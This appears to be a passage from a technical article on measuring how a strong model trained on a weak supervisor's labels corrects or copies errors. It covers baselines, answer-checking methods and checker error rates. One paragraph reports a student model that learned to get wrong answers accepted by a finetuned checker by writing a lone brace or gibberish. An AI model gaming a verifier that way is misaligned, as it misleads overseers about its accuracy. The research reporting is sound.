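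They also split the test questions using a copy of the student trained on ground truth in place of the untrained student. Where this copy was right and the supervisor was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Where the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of the 42.2% may be luck, though. Two training runs of one model can err on different questions, as the twin image classifiers described earlier did, so a second copy trained on ground truth would probably get some of the first copy's errors right. Training such a copy would show how much of the 42.2% remains after accounting for luck.

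### Choosing an untrained baseline

The simplest way to test an untrained student is zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question and no examples, but this can badly underestimate what the student knows. A pretrained model continues text and may not treat a prompt as a question to answer correctly. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) argues that prompting such models can't reliably separate reasoning errors from a failure to attempt the task. Yuan and colleagues' untrained 7-billion-parameter student scored 14% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question. Ignorance alone doesn't explain a score that far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

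Small changes to the prompt can also affect measured accuracy. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy of about 75% on a task where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%, and suspect that prompt format accounts for part of the difference. A low baseline makes any training method look better. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a failed attempt to replicate the gains that seven papers claimed from reinforcement learning. The attempt failed because the papers had reported scores for the models before training that were well below those published elsewhere.

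Few-shot prompting puts some worked examples before the question. If their labels are random, the examples show the task and the answer format without revealing which answers are right. Shrivastava and colleagues found that such prompts recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On a dataset of response preferences, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of accuracy with correctly labelled ones. But on a fourth task, guessing a blogger's gender, random labels made the model significantly worse than zero-shot, so this baseline isn't always stronger than zero-shot prompting.

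A weakly supervised student has been finetuned, so the closest control is another copy finetuned in the same format on labels that carry no outside information. Coin-flip labels are a poor choice because enough training on them would teach the student to answer at random. Labels that the student generates itself avoid this problem. In Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues search for true-or-false labels that the model can predict well from one another and that satisfy simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. They then finetune the model on those labels.

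When judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 77.0% accuracy with its own ICM labels, 78.1% with true labels and 75.1% with labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model. Zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing across the paper's three main benchmarks. A study that compared only the GPT-4o run with zero-shot prompting would have credited GPT-4o's labels with a gain that the Llama model could achieve without them.

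Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets, but simpler label-free methods did almost as well as true labels on training sets of about 2,000 items. Repeatedly using the model's predictions as new examples, while keeping them logically consistent, recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one finetuned on true labels. With about 30,000 items, true labels added roughly 10 points of accuracy and the label-free methods mostly added nothing, probably because the larger runs taught the model something new.

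Label-free controls can also underestimate what the student knows. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested them on data with a distracting feature. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Even flawed weak labels could help there by indicating which distinction matters. A student that does better with those labels than with its own has gained something from its supervisor.

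Yuan and colleagues ran something close to an uninformative-label control for worked solutions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter student only on the 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor's solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The student's average score over five benchmarks still rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, compared with 45.6% after training on all the solutions. Most of the gain didn't depend on right final answers, although a solution with a wrong ending may contain many correct steps.

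The student may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. Several studies have found that Qwen models improve at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewards random or incorrect answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the test on problems that could not have been in the training data, and found that only accurate rewards raised the model above its original performance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that the gains from faulty rewards were especially large for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student in Yuan and colleagues' wrong-answer experiment. That experiment would be more convincing if it were repeated on new problems and with another family of models.

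### Training questions and held-out questions

A student that correctly answers a mislabeled training question has departed from a label it was trained to reproduce. With enough repetition, it could memorize every label, and its correction rate on those questions would fall to zero. It has no labels to memorize for held-out questions, so it repeats the supervisor's error there only if it has learned a pattern behind the error or would have made the same mistake anyway. Corrections on training questions matter for cleaning up a dataset, and corrections on held-out questions matter for using the student on new work.

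Burns and colleagues report held-out results, and when they made the weak labels, they kept related items, such as those sharing a question, in the same half of the data. Held-out scoring doesn't rule out overfitting to the supervisor. In some of their runs with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy against the true answers rose and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. No item had repeated, so the student was probably learning the supervisor's typical mistakes rather than memorizing items. On the language tasks, stopping when this accuracy peaked, which requires the true answers, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the end of training.

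Goel and colleagues found that students fall back on their initial leanings more often on held-out questions than on training questions. Some corrections on held-out questions may therefore be answers the student would have given before training, and identifying them requires a comparison with the untrained baseline.

### Which corrections should count

There is a good case for counting every overruled error, because a right answer is equally useful to the person relying on it whether the student learned it recently or knew it from pretraining. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as eliciting what the strong model already knows, not teaching it new capabilities. On that view, it is a success when the student keeps a right answer after training on flawed labels. Where the supervisor was wrong, student A started with 80 right answers and kept 50, and student B started with 200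 and kept 140.

One objection to crediting weak supervision whenever the student is right and the supervisor is wrong is that an untrained student would also score well. On MATH500, Yuan and colleagues' untrained student was 28 points ahead of its 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, so it must have been right on at least 140 problems that the supervisor got wrong. Counting those as corrections would reward a method that left the student unchanged. Burns and colleagues' chess students sometimes did worse than the same model without finetuning.

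The full correction rate is the right measure of how far a finished student can be trusted where its supervisor fails. Showing that weak labels improved the student requires the change in that rate over training, measured against the strongest baseline that uses no outside information about the answers. Calculating the change already requires the full rate, so a paper that reports the change can easily report both.

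## Deciding when a free-form answer is right and when two answers are the same

The table of cells for free-form answers is based on the assumptions that each question has one right answer and that the answer's wording doesn't matter. Both assumptions are often false for real answers, even when the grader works as intended.

Free-form answers need two checks, whereas yes-or-no labels need only one. A correctness check takes a question and one model's answer, usually with a reference answer, and determines whether the model's answer is right. A sameness check takes the question and both models' answers and determines whether they amount to the same answer. Counting corrections and new errors requires only the correctness check, and the sameness check is needed only to tell copied errors from changed ones.

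Researchers sometimes use one procedure to decide both whether an answer is right and whether two answers are the same. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) groups responses from several models with equivalent final answers, and uses the same equivalence test to compare answers with the ground truth. This is convenient, but the two checks can give contradictory results.

### Six ways to check an answer

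| Procedure | What goes in | What it decides | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Answer and reference | Whether every character agrees | The same answer in another form |
| Normalisation | Answer, reference and rewriting rules | Whether they agree after rewriting | Forms that no rule covers |
| Symbolic equivalence | Two expressions that software can parse | Whether their difference is zero | Whether the question asked for a particular form |
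| Comparison by a model | Question, reference, answer and instructions | Whether the answer matches the reference for this question | Differences the model overlooks or excuses |
| Unit tests | Program, test inputs and expected outputs | Whether the outputs are right on those inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Formal proof checker | Formal statement and formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement matches the original problem |

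The first four are answer checkers, which compare an answer with a reference. Unit tests and proof checkers are verifiers, which judge an output without a matching reference solution. (Many papers call both kinds verifiers.)

Exact match works when answers come from a small fixed set, such as option letters. Otherwise it rejects correct answers that are written slightly differently from the reference. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers can reject, including "f(x)=2x" when the reference has a space before the x, and "∞" when the reference has "+∞".

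Mathematics checkers therefore usually combine several steps. The one in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) first extracts the final answer from the box that models conventionally put it in. If there is no box, it looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is". It never uses the last number in the text as a fallback, because that number could match the reference by coincidence. It then normalises both answers by standardising fractions and roots and removing units and currency symbols. If both can be read as numbers, it accepts a difference of up to 10⁻⁶. As a last resort, it subtracts one expression from the other and accepts the answer if the difference simplifies to zero.

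An answer of 0.5 fails an exact match with 1/2 but passes the numerical step. The formulas n(n + 1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2 aren't numbers, but they match because their difference simplifies to zero. An answer of 2.909 fails against 32/11 because they differ by about 0.00009. The checker in *CoSineVerifier* (2025) accepts that pair because it allows rounding to two decimal places.

Symbolic software can be too strict or too lenient when comparing answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that it rejected a correct infinite product because the answer called the index m and the reference called it n. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, note that an equivalent but unsimplified expression should be marked wrong when the task is to simplify. A model asked to factor x² − 1 could repeat "x² − 1", and software that only checks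 whether the difference from (x − 1)(x + 1) is zero would accept it.

Missing units cause similar trouble. *CoSineVerifier* tells its checker to ignore missing units, so 16 matches 16 km. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) accepts 6.79 for a torque of 6.79 Nm only because the question specified newton metres. Removing all units before comparing answers would also make 6.79 match, but it would make 5 km match 5 m.

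Reordering the numbers changes an answer if it is a point such as (1, 2), but not if it is a set such as {1, 2}. The grading instructions in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ignore order unless the problem specifies an ordered answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which mathematics checkers gave different results for a correct list of ten integers because the model had reordered it and split it between two boxes.

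In all these cases, the right verdict depends on the question as well as the two answers. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may be interchangeable in an applied problem that calls for a rounded value. A language model used as a checker can take the question into account. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) prompts the model to judge whether the final answer means the same as the reference "with respect to the question", and to disregard the reasoning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that using a model to compare answers with a reference agreed with human graders better than multiple choice did, although it adds that this method became viable only recently.

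Nobody can inspect the standard a model applies when it checks answers. Zhao and colleagues address this by turning recurring checker errors into small pieces of code. Each piece returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a model decides only when all of them abstain. The code handled 32% of the items in four benchmarks of answer checkers. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements with the benchmarks' labels and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to checker mistakes. Better software can't settle many of the ambiguous cases, so researchers need to choose a convention for them before counting corrections.

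Unit tests make it unnecessary to compare the text of two programs. A program that adds the integers from 1 to n in a loop shares almost no text with one that computes n(n + 1)/2, but both pass the same tests. Tests can also show whether two wrong programs make the same mistake. A loop that stops one number early and a program that computes n(n − 1)/2 both return 6 for n = 4, where the right answer is 10. They also return the same wrong output for every larger n, so this is a copied error despite the different code. A program that returned 16 would be a changed error.

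### Formal statements

Proof checkers give the firmest verdicts, but only on whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Lean, the checker most widely used in this research, verifies every proof with a small core program called the kernel. *SemantEq* (2026) stresses that the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the original problem.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In a faithful version, some point is at least as high as every other point. Swapping the order of "some" and "every" gives the claim that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a proof of that claim, so a student that submitted one would seem to have solved the problem.

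To test whether two formal statements are the same, a program can try to prove that each implies the other, as *ProofBridge* (2025) does. However, any two provable statements pass this test, because each can be proved without using the other. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore counts a proof of equivalence only if each direction actually uses the statement it starts from. It treats such a proof as evidence that the two statements have the same truth conditions, but this doesn't show that both express the original problem.

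*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Lean therefore can't show whether a student copied its supervisor's reasoning.

### Both right, yet in disagreement

Suppose a question asks how many citations a paper has, and the reference answer is 120,000. The supervisor answers 115,000 and the student answers 124,000. Both count as correct under the grading instructions for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, because a number only has to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same wording. But 124,000 would count as incorrect if the reference answer were 115,000.

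The check is therefore not transitive, since both models' answers match the reference but not each other. This adds a cell that the earlier table didn't have, in which both models are right but disagree. Any tolerance can allow this, because answers on opposite sides of the reference can be up to twice the tolerance apart. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) specifies an acceptable range of 118,000 to 122,000 for the citation question. Under that range both models are wrong, but a supervisor that said 118,000 and a student that said 122,000 would both be right and still disagree.

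Ranges can do the same. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials science questions based on figures, accepts any range that overlaps the correct one. If the correct range is 250–275, then 240–255 and 270–300 both pass, although they have no value in common.

When a language model checks whether answers are the same, its judgments can be inconsistent even without a tolerance. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) notes that equivalence of meaning is transitive in principle, but its automated check sometimes accepts pairs that aren't quite equivalent. The resulting groups might therefore depend on the order of comparison, though this caused no noticeable problem in practice. The direction of the question can matter too. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) asked people whether a second answer conveyed at least the same information as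 the first. By this test, a fuller answer may be able to replace a shorter one but not the other way round.

Graders also sometimes make the opposite mistake, marking one answer right and an equivalent answer wrong. *Beyond Compilation* examined 54 rejected formalisations and used Lean to prove that four were equivalent to versions human reviewers had accepted for the same statement. If the supervisor had given one answer in such a pair and the student the other, the grades would show a correction or a new error even though the models agreed.

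Aggarwal and colleagues got non-transitive verdicts when they used a model to find the majority among eight answers. For each pair judged equivalent, they checked whether the model had given both answers the same verdict against each of the other distinct answers. If the verdicts agreed less than 60% of the time, they cut the link between the pair. They then grouped the answers that were still connected. This works less well with only a weak label, a student's answer and a reference, because each pair has only one other answer to be compared with. If the reference matches both the weak label and the student's answer, but those two don't match each other, the algorithm cuts whichever link it examines first, so a right answer is marked wrong only because its link came first.

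A simpler rule gives correctness priority:

1. Grade each model's answer separately against the reference or with a verifier.
2. If at least one answer is right, use only the grades to assign the question to "both right", "correction" or "new error".
3. If both are wrong, compare the answers in both directions. Count a copied error if they match both ways, and a changed error otherwise.
4. Calculate disagreement from these cells instead of from the raw text.

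Two different answers can both be right, so the rule doesn't flag them. But if the sameness check matches an answer marked right with one marked wrong, one of the verdicts is probably mistaken and a person should look at the question again.

The fourth step matters because the earlier formulas assumed that no two right answers differ. In the middle column of the free-form example, the models disagreed on 350 of 1,000 questions, with 150 corrections, 50 new errors and 150 changed errors. Suppose the raw comparison also counts as disagreements 40 questions that both models answered correctly but differently. Raw disagreement rises to 390, and the formula gives (390 + 100 − 150) / 2 = 170 corrections, 20 too many. The shortcut based on the supervisor's right answers overcounts by more, because the student now appears to depart from 90 of them instead of 50. Adding the net gain of 100 gives 190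 corrections, 40 too many.

Under this rule, mistakes in the sameness check can't change the number of corrections. They only move questions between copied errors and changed errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two kinds of mistake: splitting one answer into several groups inflates disagreement, and merging different answers hides it. Splitting would make a student seem to copy fewer errors than it does.

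### Several valid answers

Some questions accept any one of several answers, and others require all of them. If a model has to name a prime number below 10, then 3 and 7 are both right, and a student that replaces one with the other has neither corrected an error nor introduced one. If it has to solve x² = 4, an answer of 2 alone is incomplete. A reference that lists the values doesn't show whether one is enough or all are required, so the checker needs to see the question. Liu and colleagues found that checkers sometimes demanded every listed answer when one was enough. For a case where every answer is required, the grading prompt in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) marks "Malia" incorrect when the reference is "Malia and Sasha".

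Free-form questions often have too many valid answers to list. A programming problem might ask for any path between two points in a network, and there could be millions. If the student's answer is compared with one stored example, a different valid path would look like an error. *AutoCode* (2025) describes the usual solution, a custom program that tests whether the proposed path is valid. *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 out of 100 randomly chosen contest problems required such a program.

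The custom programs take effort to write and can have faults. *CodeContests+* (2025) has a language model write them, and *CodeHacker* (2026) searches for outputs that these programs wrongly accept or reject. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) avoids the difficulty by leaving out every problem with several valid outputs. This exclusion makes grading more reliable, but a correction rate measured on the remaining problems may not hold for open-ended ones.

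### Answers that abstain

A model can also decline to answer, and graders differ in how they treat this. SimpleQA's instructions have a separate grade, "not attempted", for replies such as "I don't know". The same grade covers "more than 50k" when the reference is 120,000, because the reply neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* marks a solution incorrect if it has no clear final answer. Liu and colleagues label refusals "invalid", along with outputs that broke off or repeated themselves. But an output that hit a length limit is not really an abstention, and the model may produce an answer if it is run again with a higher limit.

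If abstentions count as errors, a student that replaces a wrong weak label with "I don't know" has made a changed error. This hides a useful difference, since a person relying on the student would usually prefer an admission of ignorance to a new wrong answer. Keeping abstentions separate gives nine cells:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Student abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor right** | both right | new error | answer withheld |
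| **Supervisor wrong** | correction | copied or changed error | error withdrawn |
| **Supervisor abstains** | answer supplied | error added | both abstain |

The difference in accuracy now has four parts:

net gain = corrections + answers supplied − new errors − answers withheld

When the weak supervisor abstains on a question, it gives no wrong answer to correct, so an answer from the strong model does not count as a correction. The correction rate's denominator therefore excludes these questions.

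Questions on which only the student abstained should stay in the count. Suppose the supervisor makes 400 errors, and the student corrects 150, abstains on 60 and gets 190 wrong. Its correction rate is 150 / 400, or 37.5%. Excluding the abstentions would raise the rate to 150 / 340, or about 44%, so a student could score higher just by abstaining whenever it was unsure. Reporting the abstentions next to the rate over all 400 errors avoids rewarding that.

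Some graders include a grade for partial answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses it for answers that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. To count corrections, researchers have to decide in advance whether to treat these answers as right or wrong.

### Judging solutions instead of producing them

Researchers can avoid most of these complications by having both models label a proposed solution correct or incorrect, as Burns and colleagues did with multiple-choice answers. The yes-or-no formulas then apply again. Aggarwal and colleagues use a prompt that asks for this kind of label, as a score of 1 or 0. Someone still has to determine whether each solution is right, but only once, when building the test.

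A correction now means that the student correctly judged a solution that the supervisor misjudged. The student can sometimes do this without being able to solve the problem. For example, it can reject 17 × 23 = 392 because the product of two odd numbers is odd, even if it can't work out that the answer is 391. Lucky guesses are also more likely. If half the proposed solutions are right, a student that guesses will "correct" half of its supervisor's errors, whereas it would almost never guess a three-digit product correctly.

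Some evidence suggests that models recognise correct answers more easily than they produce them. Aggarwal and colleagues took mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, and removed the options. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 57.2% for OpenAI's o3 and from 69.3% to 53.7% for Qwen3-235B. (The paper's text gives smaller falls, apparently because it uses averages that include problems from other sources.) In one example, Qwen3-235B reached the right answer by working backwards from the options, but made false assumptions without them. Choosing among options differs from judging a single solution, but both give the model a candidate to test.

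Judging an answer isn't always easier than writing one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a model that rejected a valid proof because the proof used closed intervals where the model expected a standard construction with open ones, though both work equally well. A student might write the usual proof correctly and still misjudge an unusual one.

Sometimes judging a solution requires solving the problem. In another example from Aggarwal and colleagues, a model had to find the narrowest interval guaranteed to contain a physical system's energy. The proposed solution put the upper end at about −44.19, although the data justified −44.28. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters followed the solution's argument and accepted it. A judge with 32 billion parameters worked out the tighter limit and rejected the solution. A correction like this is much stronger evidence of the student's own ability than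 spotting that an even number can't be the product of two odd ones.

Asking for an explanation can help to tell these cases apart. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) scores judgements in two ways. One counts only the label, and the other also requires a model that correctly answers "false" to give an explanation that matches the reference. The stricter score removes some lucky guesses, but two models can both reject a solution and blame different steps, so the researcher must again decide whether two free-form explanations say the same thing.

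## How checker errors bias the correction rate

Counting corrections requires correct verdicts on both models' answers, but checkers make mistakes. Let α be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts (false accepts), and β the share of right answers that it rejects (false rejects). This α is unrelated to the α in the confidence loss or the expansion theory. These two rates determine how far measured accuracy is off. The error in the correction rate also depends on whether the checker misjudges both models' answers to the same question.

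### Accuracy, net gain and PGR

A checker accepts a share 1 − β of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones. Adding the two gives:

observed accuracy = α + (1 − α − β) × true accuracy

With α = 2% and β = 10%, a supervisor that is right on 60% of questions scores 54.8%, and a student that is right on 70% scores 63.6%. The observed score is too low when true accuracy is above α / (α + β), as in these two cases, and too high when it is below (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*). That threshold is about 17% here, so the same checker would overstate the accuracy of a model that got nearly every question wrong.

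Subtracting the supervisor's observed accuracy from the student's removes the first α:

observed net gain = (1 − α − β) × true net gain

The ten-point gain therefore shrinks to 8.8 points. The factor 1 − α − β, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) derives the same factor for reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier, where it scales down the training signal.

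PGR divides one difference in accuracy by another, so J cancels. For example, the checker measures a strong ceiling of 80% as 72.4%, but PGR is still (63.6 − 54.8) / (72.4 − 54.8) = 0.5. This holds only if J is above zero and the checker has the same two error rates for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

### Corrections that the checker adds or hides

The correction count has no such protection. A checker reports a correction whenever it rejects the supervisor's answer and accepts the student's, which can happen in any of the five cells. The table uses the middle column of the earlier free-form example, with α = 2% and β = 10%. It shows one version in which the checker's mistakes on the two answers are independent, and another in which agreeing answers are identical strings that always get the same verdict.

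| True cell | Questions | Chance of a reported correction if independent | Reported, independent mistakes | Reported, same verdict on identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 550 | β(1 − β) = 9% | 49.5 | 0 |
| Correction | 150 | (1 − α)(1 − β) = 88.2% | 132.3 | 132.3 |
| New error | 50 | αβ = 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Copied error | 100 | α(1 − α) = 1.96% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Changed error | 150 | α(1 − α) = 1.96% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
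| Total | 1,000 | | 186.8 | 135.3 |

The supervisor's observed accuracy is 54.8% in both versions, so it appears to make 452 errors. The true correction rate is 37.5%, but the measured rate is 41.3% (187 / 452) if the checker's mistakes are independent and 29.9% (135 / 452) if identical answers share a verdict.

The bias reverses direction because of the supervisor's right answers that the checker rejects, which make up 60 of the 452 apparent errors. The student usually gives the same right answer. If the checker's mistakes are independent, it usually accepts the student's answer, so the student seems to correct about 83% of these false errors, which raises the overall rate. If identical answers share a verdict, the checker rejects the student's matching answer too, so almost none of the 60 look corrected. They still count in the denominator and lower the rate. On the supervisor's 392 real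 errors that the checker rejected, the observed rate is about 35% in both versions.

The count of new errors changes even more. The true count is 50, but the checker counts about 99 with independent mistakes and 47 with shared verdicts. The observed net gain is 88 questions in both cases, so neither the accuracies nor PGR would distinguish them.

Most real comparisons fall between these two cases. A rule-based checker gives identical strings the same verdict, but it may give different verdicts when the models write the same answer differently. A mistake in the reference answer makes the checker reject both models' right answers, however they are written. Some tests give different verdicts even on the same program. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for code, describes tests with time and memory limits that sometimes failed the official fix. In the worked example, the upward and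 downward biases happen to cancel if the checker gives matching verdicts on about a third of the agreeing answers and independent verdicts on the rest.

### When the checker treats the models differently

A checker's error rates also depend on how a model writes its answers. Suppose the checker never accepts a wrong answer, but rejects 2% of the supervisor's right answers and 16% of the student's, perhaps because the student uses a notation that the checker's rules don't cover. Both models then score 58.8%, which hides the student's ten-point gain. If the checker's mistakes on the two models' answers are independent, it counts 135 corrections and 135 new errors, when the true numbers are 150 and 50.

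The same difference in reverse can produce false corrections. Suppose a student gives the same answers as its supervisor, right or wrong, but in a tidier format. If the checker rejects 16% of the supervisor's 600 right answers and 2% of the student's, it will count about 94 corrections and 10 new errors, for a measured correction rate of 19%.

A student trained on weak labels may pick up its supervisor's format, which would keep the checker's error rates similar for both. Those rates are more likely to differ for the strong ceiling, which learns from reference answers and may come to write in the form that the checker handles best. If the checker made no false rejects on the ceiling's answers but kept its original error rates on the other two models, the ceiling would score 80.4% instead of 72.4%, and PGR would be 0.34 instead of 0.5.

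Checkers can also reject more right answers when the questions are difficult. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a widely used rule-based checker for mathematics rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models. They attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems whose answers the rules can't match. Such problems are probably common among the questions the supervisor got wrong. If the checker rejected 20% of the student's 150 right answers to those questions instead of 10%, it would miss 30 corrections instead of 15.

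Tests for programs can favour one way of writing code. *AuraForge* examined 179 wrong verdicts by security tests and traced many of them to tests written with one implementation in mind. A student whose code happened to resemble that implementation would have an advantage over a supervisor whose code was equally correct but organised differently.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example of unequal error rates reversing a comparison. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult question-answering benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The verdicts of Mistral Large, another language model, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. This judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, which is close to useless, and 0.38 on Qwen's. A second judge also put Gemma behind, by 11.5 points. If Qwen had been the supervisor and Gemma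 the student, a real improvement would have looked like a large loss.

Training against a checker can also raise the false-accept rate for the student alone. Huang and colleagues finetuned a language model as a checker and used it to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The student learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. On a general science dataset, the average reward ended up about 0.2 higher than GPT-4o's verdicts would have given, so accuracy measured with the finetuned checker would have been about 20 percentage points too high. Researchers who train a student against one checker should therefore use a different one to count the student's corrections.

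### Measured error rates

Researchers need answers known to be right to measure a false-reject rate, and answers known to be wrong to measure a false-accept rate. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from several models. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. Two people repeated the comparison on 1,000 answers, including some from a fifth, general science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). The table gives false-reject rates for answers from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

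| Checker | Type | False-reject rate on the four mathematics datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Verl | mostly string matching | 8–22% |
| Qwen-Math | rules that interpret formulas | 5–14% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | rules that interpret formulas | 5–12% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | rules, then a trained model for rejected answers | 0.4–2.4% |

On the general science dataset, the three rule-based checkers rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. The worked example's β of 10% is therefore realistic for rule-based checking of mathematics, but far too low for more varied answers.

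The rate of false accepts is harder to work out from the results, because Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision also depends on how many of the checked answers were right. On the hardest mathematics dataset, Math-Verify had a precision of 98.8% and accepted 87.7% of right answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 2.5% of wrong answers if 70% of the answers it checked were right, and nearly 10% if 90% were right.

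Checkers based on language models can have much higher false-accept rates on unusual outputs than on ordinary wrong answers. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted a blank or a stray symbol as the answer in about 30% of trials. The rate was 0.2% for xVerify-3B, a model trained to give a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Such outputs are rare among wrong answers, so an average false-accept rate can hide this weakness.

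In *TinyV*, a 7-billion-parameter model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 of the properly formatted answers. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. Readers could easily mistake the 38.5%, which is a share of the rejected answers, for the false-reject rate β, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. The model gave about a million answers, so 226,000 rejections would leave about 774,000 accepted. If nearly all of those were right, β would be about 87 / (87 + 774), or 10%. This estimate is rough because it ignores answers that failed the formatting check.

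The share of rejected answers that are actually right, measured on one model, can't be applied to another, even if α and β stay the same. With the rates in the worked example, the share is 13% for the supervisor, 19% for the student and 29% for the strong ceiling. More accurate models give the checker fewer wrong answers to reject, so false rejections make up more of all rejections.

False rejects can also lower pass@k. At one stage of reinforcement learning in *TinyV*, with eight attempts per problem, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35%. That checker would make an untrained student's baseline too low.

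For code, incomplete tests cause false accepts and faulty tests cause false rejects. *CodeContests+* has a good design for measuring both. It ran each problem's tests on up to 100 submissions known to be right and up to 100 known to be wrong, covering 10,166 problems and 1.72 million submissions. α is the share of wrong submissions accepted, and β is the share of right ones rejected.

Other audits examine only the programs that passed. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experienced programmers reviewed 216 bug fixes that passed the tests but differed from the official fix, and rejected four (1.9%). Like precision, this figure isn't α, because it leaves out the wrong programs that the tests caught.

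Audits of larger programming tasks have found more faults. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) concludes that code changes can be wrong even if they pass every test written by a project's developers. The study covered 877 changes that had passed the tests used by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 68 of them failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. In newly generated tests, the behavior of 260 differed suspiciously from that of the official solution. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Between 29% and 95% of that sample could therefore be wrong, and auditing more cases wouldn't narrow the range unless someone settled what the programs were supposed to do.

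Another audit reviewed in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* traced wrong verdicts to the software that reads the test results. Fixing that software changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified, though the tests stayed the same.

Low error rates are often estimated from very few mistakes. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports false-accept and false-reject rates of 2.0% each, based on an audit of 200 cases that found two of each error. Each rate corresponds to two mistakes in 100 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%.

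An audit can also focus on cases where two checkers disagree. Aggarwal and colleagues had eight people review 200 answers on which a rule-based checker and the o3 model gave opposite verdicts, with each checker accepting half of them. This is an efficient way to find out which checker to trust, but it doesn't give either one's overall error rates, because it leaves out mistakes that both checkers made.

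### Correcting the accuracies

Researchers who know α and β can solve the accuracy equation for the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical tests:

estimated accuracy = (observed accuracy − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the supervisor in the example, (54.8% − 2%) / 0.88 recovers the original 60%. To estimate α and β, people grade a sample of answers by hand and compare their grades with the checker's. Lee and colleagues show that the sample can have a different proportion of right answers from the test, because α is measured only on wrong answers and β only on right ones. However, the checker must behave the same way on the sample as it does on the test.

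The correction makes the estimate less certain. The table applies the variance formula given by Lee and colleagues to the supervisor's 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | ±3.0 points |
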